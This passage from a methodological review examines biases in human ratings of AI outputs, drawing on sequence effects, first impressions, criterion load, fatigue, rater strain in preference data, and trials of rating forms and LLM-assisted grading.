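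With text, the effect can go the other way. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalysed crowdworkers' scores for Spanish-to-English machine translations, given in batches of 100. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on average after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one, which is assimilation. That comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the translation being scored. In a regression that does, raising the previous score by one standard deviation raised the next by only 0.03 among reliable workers. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds average about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so the adjusted difference would be nearer 0.07.

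The effect faded as the reliable workers went through a batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still settling on how to use the scale at the start. Among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, it was 0.192 overall and did not fade. Mathur and colleagues found the reverse in two labelling tasks, where workers tended to switch from the answer they had just given. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of the same answer to end.

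*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites Beck and colleagues (2024) as finding that the order of texts affects how people label hate speech and offensive language. This effect could come from contrast or from attention fading over a session. One rater for the Estonian dataset recalled that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they felt more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is only one person's recollection of contrast, but it fits the physicians' results.

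Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order so that the carry-over averages out over several workers. A fixed order pushes everyone's scores for a given item in the same direction.

### Three wrong suggestions at the start

Contrast and assimilation concern neighbouring items. An impression of the system itself could last much longer, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each came a figure, supposedly extracted by an AI system, and the question of whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared all the figures by hand. They varied three things at random:

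- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The other seven were the same for everyone, with four wrong and three correct.
- Participants who rejected a suggestion either had to enter the correct value or did not.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers had registered four hypotheses in advance.

| Hypothesis | Result |
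|---|---|
| Having to enter the correct value leads to fewer corrections | Held |
| The first three suggestions affect later mistakes | Failed |
| Attitudes to AI affect accuracy and corrections | Held |
| A bonus improves accuracy | Failed |

The experiment found no primacy effect. If the first three screens had created a lasting impression, people who began with three wrong suggestions should have become suspicious and rejected more of the later suggestions, right or wrong. The only sign of this was a small rise in wrongly rejected suggestions, which the researchers consider possibly spurious. With this many participants, a large effect would have been hard to miss.

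The experiment by Beck and colleagues is weaker evidence that first impressions don't matter, because three wrong suggestions can only create a bad impression if people notice they are wrong. Overall, participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Everyone had also worked through one correct and one incorrect example beforehand, so they knew the system could fail. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

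Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged each table on its own, or that they already held beliefs about AI that were too firm for three screens to change. The second explanation is consistent with the results for the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were still more accurate overall. Because attitudes were not randomly assigned, this correlation does not show that they caused the difference.

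Requiring people to type a replacement value when they corrected a suggestion had a modest effect. They made fewer corrections, so they left more errors in place but also changed fewer correct suggestions to wrong ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics and time spent. This is closer to saving effort than to discounting, because a participant could notice an error and still click "correct" to avoid looking up the right figure. Requiring a written reason for every low score could have the same effect on people who score AI answers.

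### When a performance changes after the first minute

The best evidence on revising an early impression comes from studies of physicians who assess medical students and trainees. In *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, Timothy Wood and colleagues began by having 23 raters record a first impression of each of six re-enacted performances from a clinical examination and later give each a full rating. The first impressions correlated moderately with the full ratings. This correlation alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone who starts well usually continues to do well.

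Later experiments therefore changed the performance partway through. In *Implicit versus explicit first impressions in performance-based assessment* (2023), Wood, Daniels and colleagues showed physicians six videos in which the learner went from strong to weak, from weak to strong, or stayed consistent. One group of 23 rated their first impression and then scored the performance at the end. Another group of 22 only scored it at the end.

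Steinmann, Otto and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity*, ran a similar experiment with 81 Dutch physicians. Each watched four videos of an actress playing a medical student taking a patient's history. Each video stopped after 60 seconds for a first score from 1 to 10, then ran for about four more minutes before the final score. The table shows this study's results averaged across students of Dutch origin and students of Turkish or Moroccan origin. The two studies used different forms, so their scores are not comparable.

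| Performance | First impression | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues: strong, then weak | 5.94 | 3.02 |
| Wood and colleagues: weak, then strong | 2.44 | 3.96 |
| Wood and colleagues: consistent | 6.61 | 6.65 |
| Steinmann and colleagues: good start, poor ending | 7.29 | 4.06 |
| Steinmann and colleagues: poor start, good ending | 5.03 | 7.25 |

Final scores followed the change in every case. In both studies, the learner who ended well got a higher final score than the learner who ended badly, which looks like a recency effect. Stating the first impression didn't seem to commit physicians to it either. Wood and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' final scores, although with groups of 22 and 23, the study could have detected only a large difference.

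The weak part of the performance seems to have counted for more than the strong part. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, the midpoint between the strong and weak first impressions is 4.19, and both final scores for the changing performances were below it. Steinmann and colleagues also found larger changes when the performance got worse. They mention Wood's earlier suggestion that examiners fear passing someone who should not become a doctor. The scripted declines may also have been larger than the scripted improvements.

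These results rule out that physicians stick with their first impression, but not that they slightly discount what they see later. In Steinmann and colleagues' videos, the part after the first rating was about four times as long as the part before it. A rater who averaged over the whole five minutes would therefore give a final score close to the one the ending deserved, and so would a rater who slightly discounted the ending. To detect discounting, the experimenters would have needed to show the same ending after a good start and after a poor one.

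Physicians also revised their scores more for students of Turkish or Moroccan origin than for students of Dutch origin. When the performance declined, scores fell by 3.44 points for the first group and 3.05 for the second. When it improved, scores rose by 2.53 and 2.07 points, respectively. Steinmann and colleagues suggest that physicians may have watched the minority students more closely. Physicians with a stronger dislike of uncertainty lowered their scores less when the performance of a student of Dutch origin declined, but this was one of many exploratory correlations.

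The physicians' willingness to revise may not carry over to the paracetamol answer. A student who performs badly for several minutes is hard to overlook, but the wrong dose is a single number in a paragraph that otherwise reads well.

### Moving one error within an answer

A literature search found no experiment in which people scored AI outputs on many criteria while the position of the same contrary detail varied. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) compares error detection across different parts of financial documents, but its reviewers were language models, not people. They detected errors most easily in the final third, then in the first third, then in the middle. The analysis grouped errors by where they fell and did not move the same error to different positions.

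A direct test could use answers like the one about paracetamol. Each would contain one self-contained sentence, such as one stating the maximum daily dose, that reads naturally near the beginning or near the end. The experimenter would prepare every combination of three features: the sentence is right or wrong, it comes early or late, and the rest of the answer is well or badly written. The rest of the answer should be accurate even when it is badly written, because otherwise correctness scores would already be low and have little room to fall.

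The explanations predict different penalties, where the penalty is how much lower correctness scores are when the sentence is wrong. The numbers here are invented.

| Explanation | Well written, early error | Well written, late error | Badly written, early error | Badly written, late error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position makes no difference | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fading attention | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
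| Discounting or distortion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Contrast with a good opening | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each rater should see only one version of an answer, with the answers in a different random order for every rater. Most answers should contain no errors, or raters will start looking for them. Raters also need a short fact sheet that includes the correct dose. Without it, a rater could give a high score just because they didn't know the correct dose, much as many of Beck and colleagues' participants didn't understand the reporting rules.

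After the last answer, the experimenter would ask raters to mark any mistakes in it and say how serious each one is. A rater who can't find the wrong dose probably missed it. For raters who do find it, the seriousness rating helps distinguish distortion from discounting. These questions must come last, because raters who expected them would read differently.

All versions of an answer should be the same length, since *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites evidence that an explanation's length affects people's confidence in it regardless of quality. Scores on the other criteria would show whether the error had produced its own halo effect, for example by lowering the score for fluency.

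The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose correctness scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the late penalty is 0.3 points smaller in well-written answers but unchanged in badly written ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 700 scores for each of the eight versions, or 5,600 in total. If each rater scored ten answers, that would take 560 raters, about a fifth of the number in *Bias in the Loop*. This calculation treats all scores as independent, although scores from the same rater are not, and assumes that answers with and without errors are equally common. If most answers were correct, the test would need more raters.

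Half of the raters could score correctness alone while the other half scored all eight criteria. If the late penalty shrank only among raters who scored all eight, the number of criteria would be part of the cause.

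## Evidence on workload, number of criteria and fatigue

The paracetamol answer can be hard to score because the form has eight criteria, the answer is long, or the rater has been scoring all afternoon. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, scoring the criteria separately gives the rater fewer to keep in mind at once but lengthens the session.

### Measuring load

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, developed in the 1980s. After a task, people score it on six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. Researchers often average the six scores, which can hide a change in one of them. If a clearer form for rating AI outputs cut the mental demand score from 80 to 50 out of 100 and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 5 points, which a small study could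 easily miss. The questionnaire is also open to halo effects, since a person who disliked the task may give it high scores on every subscale.

Giving people a second task while they score can show how much attention they have to spare. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment* (Paravattil and Wilby, 2019) reviews six studies of examiners in the health professions. While scoring, some of the examiners wore a device on the arm that vibrated at random intervals of 10 to 90 seconds, and they pressed a button to stop it. A slow response should mean that scoring is taking up most of the examiner's attention. But a fast response doesn't prove that the examiner is coping with all the criteria, because someone who has given up on one of them also has attention to spare.

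Rating software can automatically log how long each judgement takes. A long time can mean that the task is difficult or the rater is careful, and a short time can mean that the rater is skilled or is skimming.

Evaluators can also plant errors in the outputs and count how many the rater finds. This count comes closest to measuring what evaluators want to know, but a rater may miss an error because they never knew the right answer rather than because of load. To measure the effect of load, evaluators have to plant the same errors in an easier and a harder version of the task.

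### Two criteria or seven

The main experiments on the number of criteria come from medical education. In *The Impact of Mental Workload on Rater Performance and Behaviour*, Tavares (2014) predicted that raters would do worse as the demands on them rose. In the first experiment, senior students watched recorded clinical encounters and scored them on either two or seven criteria, which the researchers called dimensions. Some raters in each group also did extra tasks meant to distract them.

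Raters who scored only two criteria noticed more of the relevant behaviours, distinguished better between performances and agreed more with each other. Tavares compared what the two groups noticed about history gathering and procedural skill, the two criteria they shared, so the result doesn't simply reflect how much each group had to look for. The distracting tasks made no difference.

The follow-up, *Selecting and Simplifying*, used experienced assessors because students might not have understood the criteria well. Agreement was again higher with two criteria than with seven. The extra task, this time rating the actors in the videos as well, again had no effect on rating quality. In interviews, assessors said they had ignored the extra task, and had prioritised and simplified the rest of the work.

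Tavares argues that raters simplify in different ways, which would explain why they agree less. Suppose each rater looks closely at only three of the seven criteria, chosen at random. Two raters will both look closely at a given criterion only 18% of the time. Each rater still gives all seven scores, so the evaluator can't see which criteria they neglected.

Tavares, Sadowski and Eva (2018), in *Asking for Less and Getting More*, tested whether several raters could split the criteria between them. In Toronto and Halifax, 88 paramedic educators each watched four nine-minute videos of paramedics treating a cardiac patient, without pausing or replaying them, then gave spoken feedback and scores. Of these educators, 23 covered all six criteria and 65 covered two each. The researchers randomly combined the results from the 65 in sets of three to make full assessments.

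| | One rater, six criteria | Three raters, two criteria each |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback statements in total | 27.7 | 42.9 |
| Statements per criterion | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Statements per rater | 27.7 | 14.3 |

Raters with two criteria gave about 55% more feedback on each one than raters with six, who were more likely to say nothing about at least one criterion. The proportion of accurate statements did not differ significantly, and the average scores for each video were almost identical. Ito and Kashima also found that scoring five criteria at once did not change the mean score, so an evaluator who looks only at averages could miss the effect of adding criteria.

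Comparing one person with three is less fair to the first group, because three raters who each covered all six criteria would have produced about 83 statements in total. Many would have been repeats, but the experiment doesn't show which arrangement gives better feedback for the same staff time.

The reliability result has the same problem. Tavares and colleagues report that scores were more reliable when three raters shared the criteria, but sharing them should improve reliability somewhat even if nobody pays closer attention. With the invented percentages from the generalizability theory example, the relative coefficient rises from 0.69 for one rater with six criteria to 0.83 for three raters with two each, because one person's general impression no longer affects all six scores. The experiments with two and seven criteria are better evidence that load matters, since they did not pool raters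 in this way.

The type of criterion may matter as much as the number. Paravattil and Wilby describe a 2015 experiment by Hurley and colleagues in which raters scored clinical examinations using checklists of 20 or 40 yes-or-no items. The longer checklist did not reduce accuracy or agreement. Accuracy averaged 86%, which may have left little room for a difference to show. Ticking whether a student did something may also take less thought than judging how well they communicated.

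### Better ratings without less measured load

In both experiments comparing two criteria with seven, Paravattil and Wilby found that raters with two criteria gave better ratings, but their measured workload was no lower. If fewer criteria improved ratings by reducing load, measured workload should have fallen too.

This may be because the measures aren't sensitive enough, the samples were too small, or load isn't the cause. Paravattil and Wilby mention research suggesting that assessors differ less in what they notice than in how they interpret it, but that doesn't easily explain why raters with seven criteria noticed fewer behaviours.

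The interviews suggest a third possibility, that raters simplify the task until it feels manageable. A rater with seven criteria who properly judges only three may feel no busier than a rater with two, and may respond to the vibrating device just as quickly. The extra load would then affect the quality of the ratings but not the workload measures. If so, an evaluator who gets a moderate NASA index score for an eight-criterion form has learned little about whether raters are using all eight criteria.

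The effect could be smaller for people rating AI outputs, because they can usually reread the text, whereas the examiners could not replay the video. A rater who forgets to check the safety of the paracetamol answer can scroll back to the dose. But rereading takes time, so raters paid per item lose money by doing it. An experiment with AI outputs would therefore need to record both the time raters take and the errors they find, because an overloaded rater might take longer, miss more, or both.

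### Long research reports

Judging an answer can be demanding even when there is only one criterion. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims in research reports written by AI agents, which answered questions the students had set in their own specialties. A report could contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim could take hours to check, so the researchers selected 40 per report.

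A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The students knew there would be tests and that their full pay depended on them. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained a planted error, such as swapping the findings of two papers. The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The students must have accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got wrong.

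These figures show that specialists miss many errors in long reports, but Huang and colleagues did not vary length or load, so we cannot tell whether either was the reason. The students might have missed just as many errors in a one-page answer, because checking which paper reported a finding means opening the papers, whatever the answer's length.

The evidence for fading attention is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot, in which Huang and colleagues observed that annotators stayed focused for the first several claims and then did worse, but they give no figures. They also noticed that annotators became slower and less accurate when a report was even slightly outside their specialty, so unfamiliar material could explain some of the decline.

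In three later rounds, the students reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, students who had been wrong adopted the agent's correct verdict in 32 of 40 cases, and students who had been right resisted an incorrect verdict in 19 of 23, so they didn't simply defer to the agents. The agents may have reduced load by doing much of the searching, but accuracy could also have risen because they supplied new evidence and because the students rechecked the same claims. A control group that rechecked the claims without agents would have shown how much rechecking alone helped.

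The students also worked faster as they became more accurate. By the last round, each claim that needed their attention took them about 30% as long as it had at the start. They knew the reports by then and had the evidence in front of them, so the shorter times don't suggest carelessness.

### Fatigue over a session

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is more reassuring about fatigue. Seven English and psychology undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story on five criteria, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. Their pace stayed stable throughout, and four of the seven reported no fatigue in a survey afterwards. Of the other three, one said that fatigue would have changed their choices and two said "maybe".

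This is consistent with the observation from the *DeepFact* pilot, because the work was much lighter. Judging by the annotators' median times, the 60 pairs took each person roughly two to seven hours. They had a week to finish, so they could presumably stop when tired. The stories also had no correct ranking, so the researchers couldn't check whether the annotators' judgement got worse without their noticing.

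One annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Each pair contained about 1,070 words, so even with no time spent on the six choices, this person would have had to read nearly 600 words a minute, more than twice the usual adult speed. The researchers kept the data because the annotator was an English major and professional reader, worked at a steady pace, and changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. But a person who skimmed every story would also work at a steady pace, and removing one of seven annotators rarely changes an average much, especially when agreement between them is barely above chance, as it was here.

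Neither study varied how long people worked or how long the outputs were. Novikova and colleagues varied the number of criteria per task for machine-generated text, but they also hid the source facts in some tasks and did not measure load.

Evaluators who already shuffle outputs could study session fatigue with little extra work by planting errors and comparing how many of them raters find early and late in a session. Because the order is random, the later outputs are no harder on average. However, raters may get better at using the rubric as they tire, which could hide the fatigue. Giving half the raters a long break midway would help separate the effects of practice and fatigue, since a break should relieve fatigue without adding practice.

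### Strain and preference data

Fatigue does limited damage if tired raters guess at random. Suppose alert raters prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one 80% of the time, and half of all choices come from tired raters who guess. The safe answer still wins 65% of the time. If the tired raters instead judge by writing quality and choose the dangerous answer 80% of the time, the two answers tie. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't fix this.

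Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that emotional strain could cause a systematic bias of this sort. They suggest that people who work under sustained distress may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. This differs from cognitive load, since even an easy task can be upsetting. In their model, the share of raters who prefer a given reply is:

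p = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share without strain, f is the fraction of judgements that people make under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the preference. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting reply higher by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

Training can then amplify this advantage. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

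The scores of raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. They provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise, but the bias would remain even if every rater were independent.

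Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a small bias could matter if it exists, but their numbers are illustrative and they have no rater data. They acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material. Their argument also depends on distress pushing preferences in one direction. Distressed raters might want comfort, but they might equally lose patience with a long, soothing reply.

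Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot that they accept would test only their measures of style. It would compare the emotional style of an open model, Tulu 3, at three stages of training. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for the preference-training stage, so a more comforting style after that stage would not be evidence that strained human raters had caused it.

A more direct test would check their prediction that raters favour comforting replies more as their exposure to distressing content increases. That would require records of individual raters, which AI companies don't normally release. Raters with more exposure may also have worked on different kinds of conversation, so the test should give the same pairs of replies to raters with high and low exposure, ideally with exposure assigned at random. Deliberately exposing people to distressing material would need ethical review, but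 a company could randomly give some raters a break from it and see whether their preferences change.

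## Trials of task designs and statistical corrections

Evaluators who want to reduce rater effects can change the form, the size of each judgement or the people who make it. They can also adjust the scores afterwards. Researchers have rarely compared these methods directly, and much of the evidence comes from machine translation and summarisation rather than long chatbot answers.

### Separating and shuffling the criteria

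A rater who scores one criterion per task has no other score on the screen to copy. When Ito and Kashima separated the criteria, workers' scores varied more across them, although day-to-day inconsistency may explain part of the change. Separating them also doubled the price of five ratings of a text from $0.05 to $0.10, so 100 full sets of ratings for each of 50 restaurant reviews would cost $500 instead of $250.

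Those reviews were short. The gap grows with longer outputs because raters must reread the text for every criterion. Suppose the paracetamol answer takes two minutes to read and each score takes ten seconds. One person can score all eight criteria in 3 minutes 20 seconds, but eight separate tasks take over 17 minutes. If four people score two criteria each, as in Tavares and colleagues' experiment with paramedic educators, the total is a little over nine minutes.

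Separating the criteria also makes some rater effects harder to measure. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* notes that asking raters for a single score per item reduces their burden but leaves less information for modelling rater effects. If each person scores only safety or only tone, researchers cannot check whether that person's scores for the two are correlated.

Shuffling the criteria takes almost no effort. Kim's experiment with essay raters gave only weak evidence that it reduces halo, but shuffling does keep the same criterion from always coming first, so any influence the first score has on the rest is spread over all the criteria.

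### Smaller judgements

Another approach is to replace one broad score with many narrow checks. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 long summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and the rest by language models that are now old. Raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary's claims. With one method, they gave the whole summary a single score. With the other, they marked each clause as supported or not, and the score was the percentage supported.

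Three people rated each summary with each method. The table shows how much their scores differed, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | One overall score | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement could come from the scale, because the percentages can't differ much if nearly every clause is accurate. For the stories, the overall scores also came from an earlier project with different raters. But the clause scores gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics matched human judgement. For biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with overall scores. Compressing a scale doesn't change a correlation, so the raters probably did agree better.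 Both methods put the systems in the same order.

Each check is simpler, but an answer with 25 clauses and eight criteria would need 200 of them. Krishna and colleagues therefore tested having each rater judge a random half of the clauses. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from judging every clause (a Kendall's correlation of 0.89), though raters' scores differed more. Judging only half the clauses is risky for safety, because each rater has a 50% chance of skipping a clause that gives the wrong dose, and with three raters there is a one in eight chance that all of them skip it.

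Counting clauses also has the same problem as averaging. If 24 of 25 clauses are right, the paracetamol answer scores 96%. Krishna and colleagues weight all clauses equally and acknowledge this as a limitation. A safety rubric needs a different rule, such as failing any answer that contains a dangerous instruction. The rubric for the news summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed had a milder rule, which capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if a summary made any claim that wasn't in the article.

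Yes/no answers help less when the question stays broad. Popp and colleagues asked five people to answer yes, no or "I don't know" on the same ten criteria that another group rated from 1 to 5. The yes/no group took longer on average, and two of the five wanted options such as "partly true". Having fewer answers to choose from does not make it easier to decide whether a text is readable, which is a harder question on any scale than whether a sentence gives the right maximum dose.

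### Evidence before the score

Raters can also record what is wrong with an output before they score it. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested this with English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Raters highlighted every problem they saw, labelled each one minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

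Kocmi and colleagues compared this with two older methods. In one, trained experts also classify each error by type. In the other, raters give a direct overall score. The first can cost up to ten times as much per passage as the second. Their benchmark was an earlier expert campaign that they considered very high in quality. The new method put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the benchmark. A new round of expert classification also matched the benchmark on 74 pairs, while direct scoring did worse.

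The marks seem to have worked mainly as a reminder. When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the marks alone, taking off 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the resulting ranking matched the benchmark less well than the ranking from the raters' overall scores. The direct scores came from an earlier campaign with different raters, so comparing them with the scores given after marking doesn't isolate the effect of marking errors first.

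Kocmi and colleagues want raters' error marks to prime the overall score. Hosking and colleagues treated the same influence as a possible distortion in their study of crowdworkers. Whether it distorts scores depends on what raters mark. Someone who has just highlighted "8 grams" as a major error is unlikely to give correctness a 4, but someone who highlights three clumsy phrases may give too low a score for correctness as well as style.

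Raters also differ greatly in how many errors they mark. Two groups using the new method marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage. With expert classification, raters marked an average of 0.53 in the new round and 3.37 in the benchmark campaign. An answer without marks may therefore contain many errors.

Raters could write a short reason before each score instead of highlighting errors. This should make it harder to score from a general impression, but Kocmi and colleagues did not test it. A rater who has already decided on a score can also usually find a reason for it. The rule should apply to high scores too, or a 5 becomes the quickest choice. To justify a 5 for safety, the rater could have to copy out the maximum dose from both the answer and the fact sheet.

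### Rater training

In training, raters usually score practice outputs, compare their scores with agreed ones and discuss the differences. This should bring their standards closer together and so reduce severity and central tendency effects. It is less clear that training would reduce halo effects, because raters who agree on what a 3 means can still let a good opening influence their scores on unrelated criteria.

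Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large educational testing companies train and monitor big pools of raters, many of whom do the work for years. They cite research that found few large rater effects in such pools. AI developers more often hire people through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects, where the pool may be small and a few unusual raters can change the results. But the testing companies also choose which raters to keep, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from training.

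Training every rater fully is expensive, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest using a many-facet Rasch model to find the raters who need it most. An evaluator could, for example, flag raters in the lowest and highest 2.5% on severity and on central tendency. This rule flags about the same share of raters however good the group is. Someone still has to read the outputs and decide whether a severe rater is wrong or has noticed what the others missed.

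### Two trials of rating forms

Researchers at Fraunhofer IIS ran two small studies of rating forms. In the first, Popp and colleagues compared four rating methods, with five people using each. Everyone judged the same eight texts, a good and a bad one from each of four language models.

| Method | Mean time | Raters needed (estimate) | Total pay (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each text from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
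| Answer yes or no about each text | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Choose between two texts | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

Raters took about 13 seconds to choose between two texts, but there were 280 choices, because eight texts form 28 pairs and raters compared every pair on ten criteria. Three of the five raters found the work tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Twenty texts would form 190 pairs, so evaluators who want comparisons need to leave most pairs out.

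The pay estimates are much less certain than the times. Popp and colleagues calculated how many raters each method would need to tell the eight texts apart, based on the size of the differences it detected. With five people per method, the estimates of those differences could easily be far too high or too low. If the true difference is half the estimate, a study needs about four times as many people. The 1-to-5 scales may well be the cheapest method, but this trial is too small to show that pairwise choices cost over 30 times as much.

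GPT-4 ranked first with every method, but the order of the other models changed from method to method. Since different people used each method, we can't tell whether the method or the people caused the changes.

In the second study, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues tried to fix the problems raters had complained about (*Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*). They redesigned the 1-to-5 form so that the source and the answer stayed visible while raters scrolled, added an introductory page, made the definitions open with a click, and put all ten criteria in one grid. Five new people scored the same eight texts.

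| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 3, the middle of the scale | 59 | 33 |
| Mean time on the rating pages | about 21 minutes | about 36 minutes |
| Written comments, average words | 52 | 177 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the new form may have encouraged slower and more careful thinking, which reduced central tendency. They say larger studies need to test this. Their results would look much the same if the form had not changed how carefully people scored.

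Each group gave 400 scores, so the fall from 59 to 33 is about five fewer middle scores per person. A single rater who used 3 for 30 of their 80 scores could account for the whole difference. The redesign also replaced the separate labels for each criterion with a scale of how far raters agreed with a statement. The middle of an agreement scale usually means "neither agree nor disagree", which is a strange answer about a text of average quality. The new labels alone could have made people avoid the middle score.

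The extra time is also hard to interpret. Mertsiotaki and colleagues put it at 16 minutes, though the page times they report give a difference closer to 14. They say raters spent most of it writing comments, so it doesn't show that raters thought longer about each score. Times on the new form varied so much that a 95% confidence interval around a 15-minute difference would run from about 4 minutes shorter to 34 minutes longer.

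The agreement figures are inconclusive. The study reports intraclass correlations of 0.965 and 0.975, both with a confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.26. An interval should contain its estimate, but this one contains neither. It also includes zero, although the study reports both results as statistically significant. There must be a mistake in the calculation or the reporting, so readers can't tell how precise the estimates are. The estimates also differ by only 0.01, and the researchers had picked texts of very different quality, which makes high agreement easy to reach.

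Keeping the answer visible still makes sense, given the complaints about scrolling. However, in the first study, the survey software could not shuffle the criteria between texts in some grid layouts, so an evaluator may have to choose between a compact page and random order.

### Grading before seeing a model's suggestion

Many developers now have a language-model judge score an output first, then ask a person to check the score. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, argues that people often agree with the judge instead of checking its work. She cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first tended to accept it even when it was wrong. If the rater of the paracetamol answer saw that the judge had given it a 5 for safety, that score would reinforce the favourable impression left by the opening. If developers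 then use the person's corrections to improve the judge, they train it partly on mistakes the person failed to correct.

The usual proposal is to have people grade first and see the judge's score later, or never. Dietz accepts that this removes the suggestion's influence but objects that it leaves people to apply a complex rubric without support. They still have to turn a long answer into a number, and they may overlook information or interpret the criteria differently. She also cites Shankar and colleagues (2024), who found that people change their criteria as they grade. A rater may therefore apply different standards to the first and fiftieth answers even without a model's influence.

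Dietz proposes that experts decide which pieces of information matter for a question and that a language model look for them in the answers. An expert could write "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day for a healthy adult" before reading any answer, so a polished opening could not affect that standard. But she reports no results from a trial comparing this with grading first. The list also covers only what the expert thought of, so an answer could give the right dose and then add dangerous advice that nobody had listed.

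In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts, first by correcting a language model's labels and then without seeing any. Working without the model's labels took about 50% longer, and agreement fell slightly. The researchers went back to showing the labels, but the fall in agreement doesn't justify that choice, because two people who rely on the same suggestion will agree more often whether it is right or wrong.

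Suggestions may do less harm when they point to possible errors instead of giving a score. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had software highlight possible errors in translations before people edited the marks and chose a score. They used software designed to catch as many errors as possible, even with some false alarms. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Evaluation quality stayed the same, and the researchers report little sign that people relied too heavily on the software.

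That figure may overstate the saving, since time per error also falls if people end up with more marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports smaller savings of 12% for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% for English-to-German when expert raters revised automatic marks instead of starting from scratch.

Evaluators can also combine the two approaches by asking raters to record a score, then showing them the judge's suggestion and letting them revise. This helps raters without taking away their independent judgement. The PhD students in Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact* study did something similar and became much more accurate, though the study had no control group. This takes longer than checking suggestions, so an evaluator might use it for a random sample of outputs and compare the first and second scores to see how much the judge influenced the raters.

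### Correcting for severity

Statistical corrections can use the same form but require several raters per output. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five, with enough overlap to link the raters. In their news-summary data, many summaries had only one rater, so the links came largely from raters who had scored other summaries of the same articles.

Their correction changed the ranking of the summarising systems. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After they adjusted for severity and central tendency, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its scores from severe raters, including one who overused the middle of the scale.

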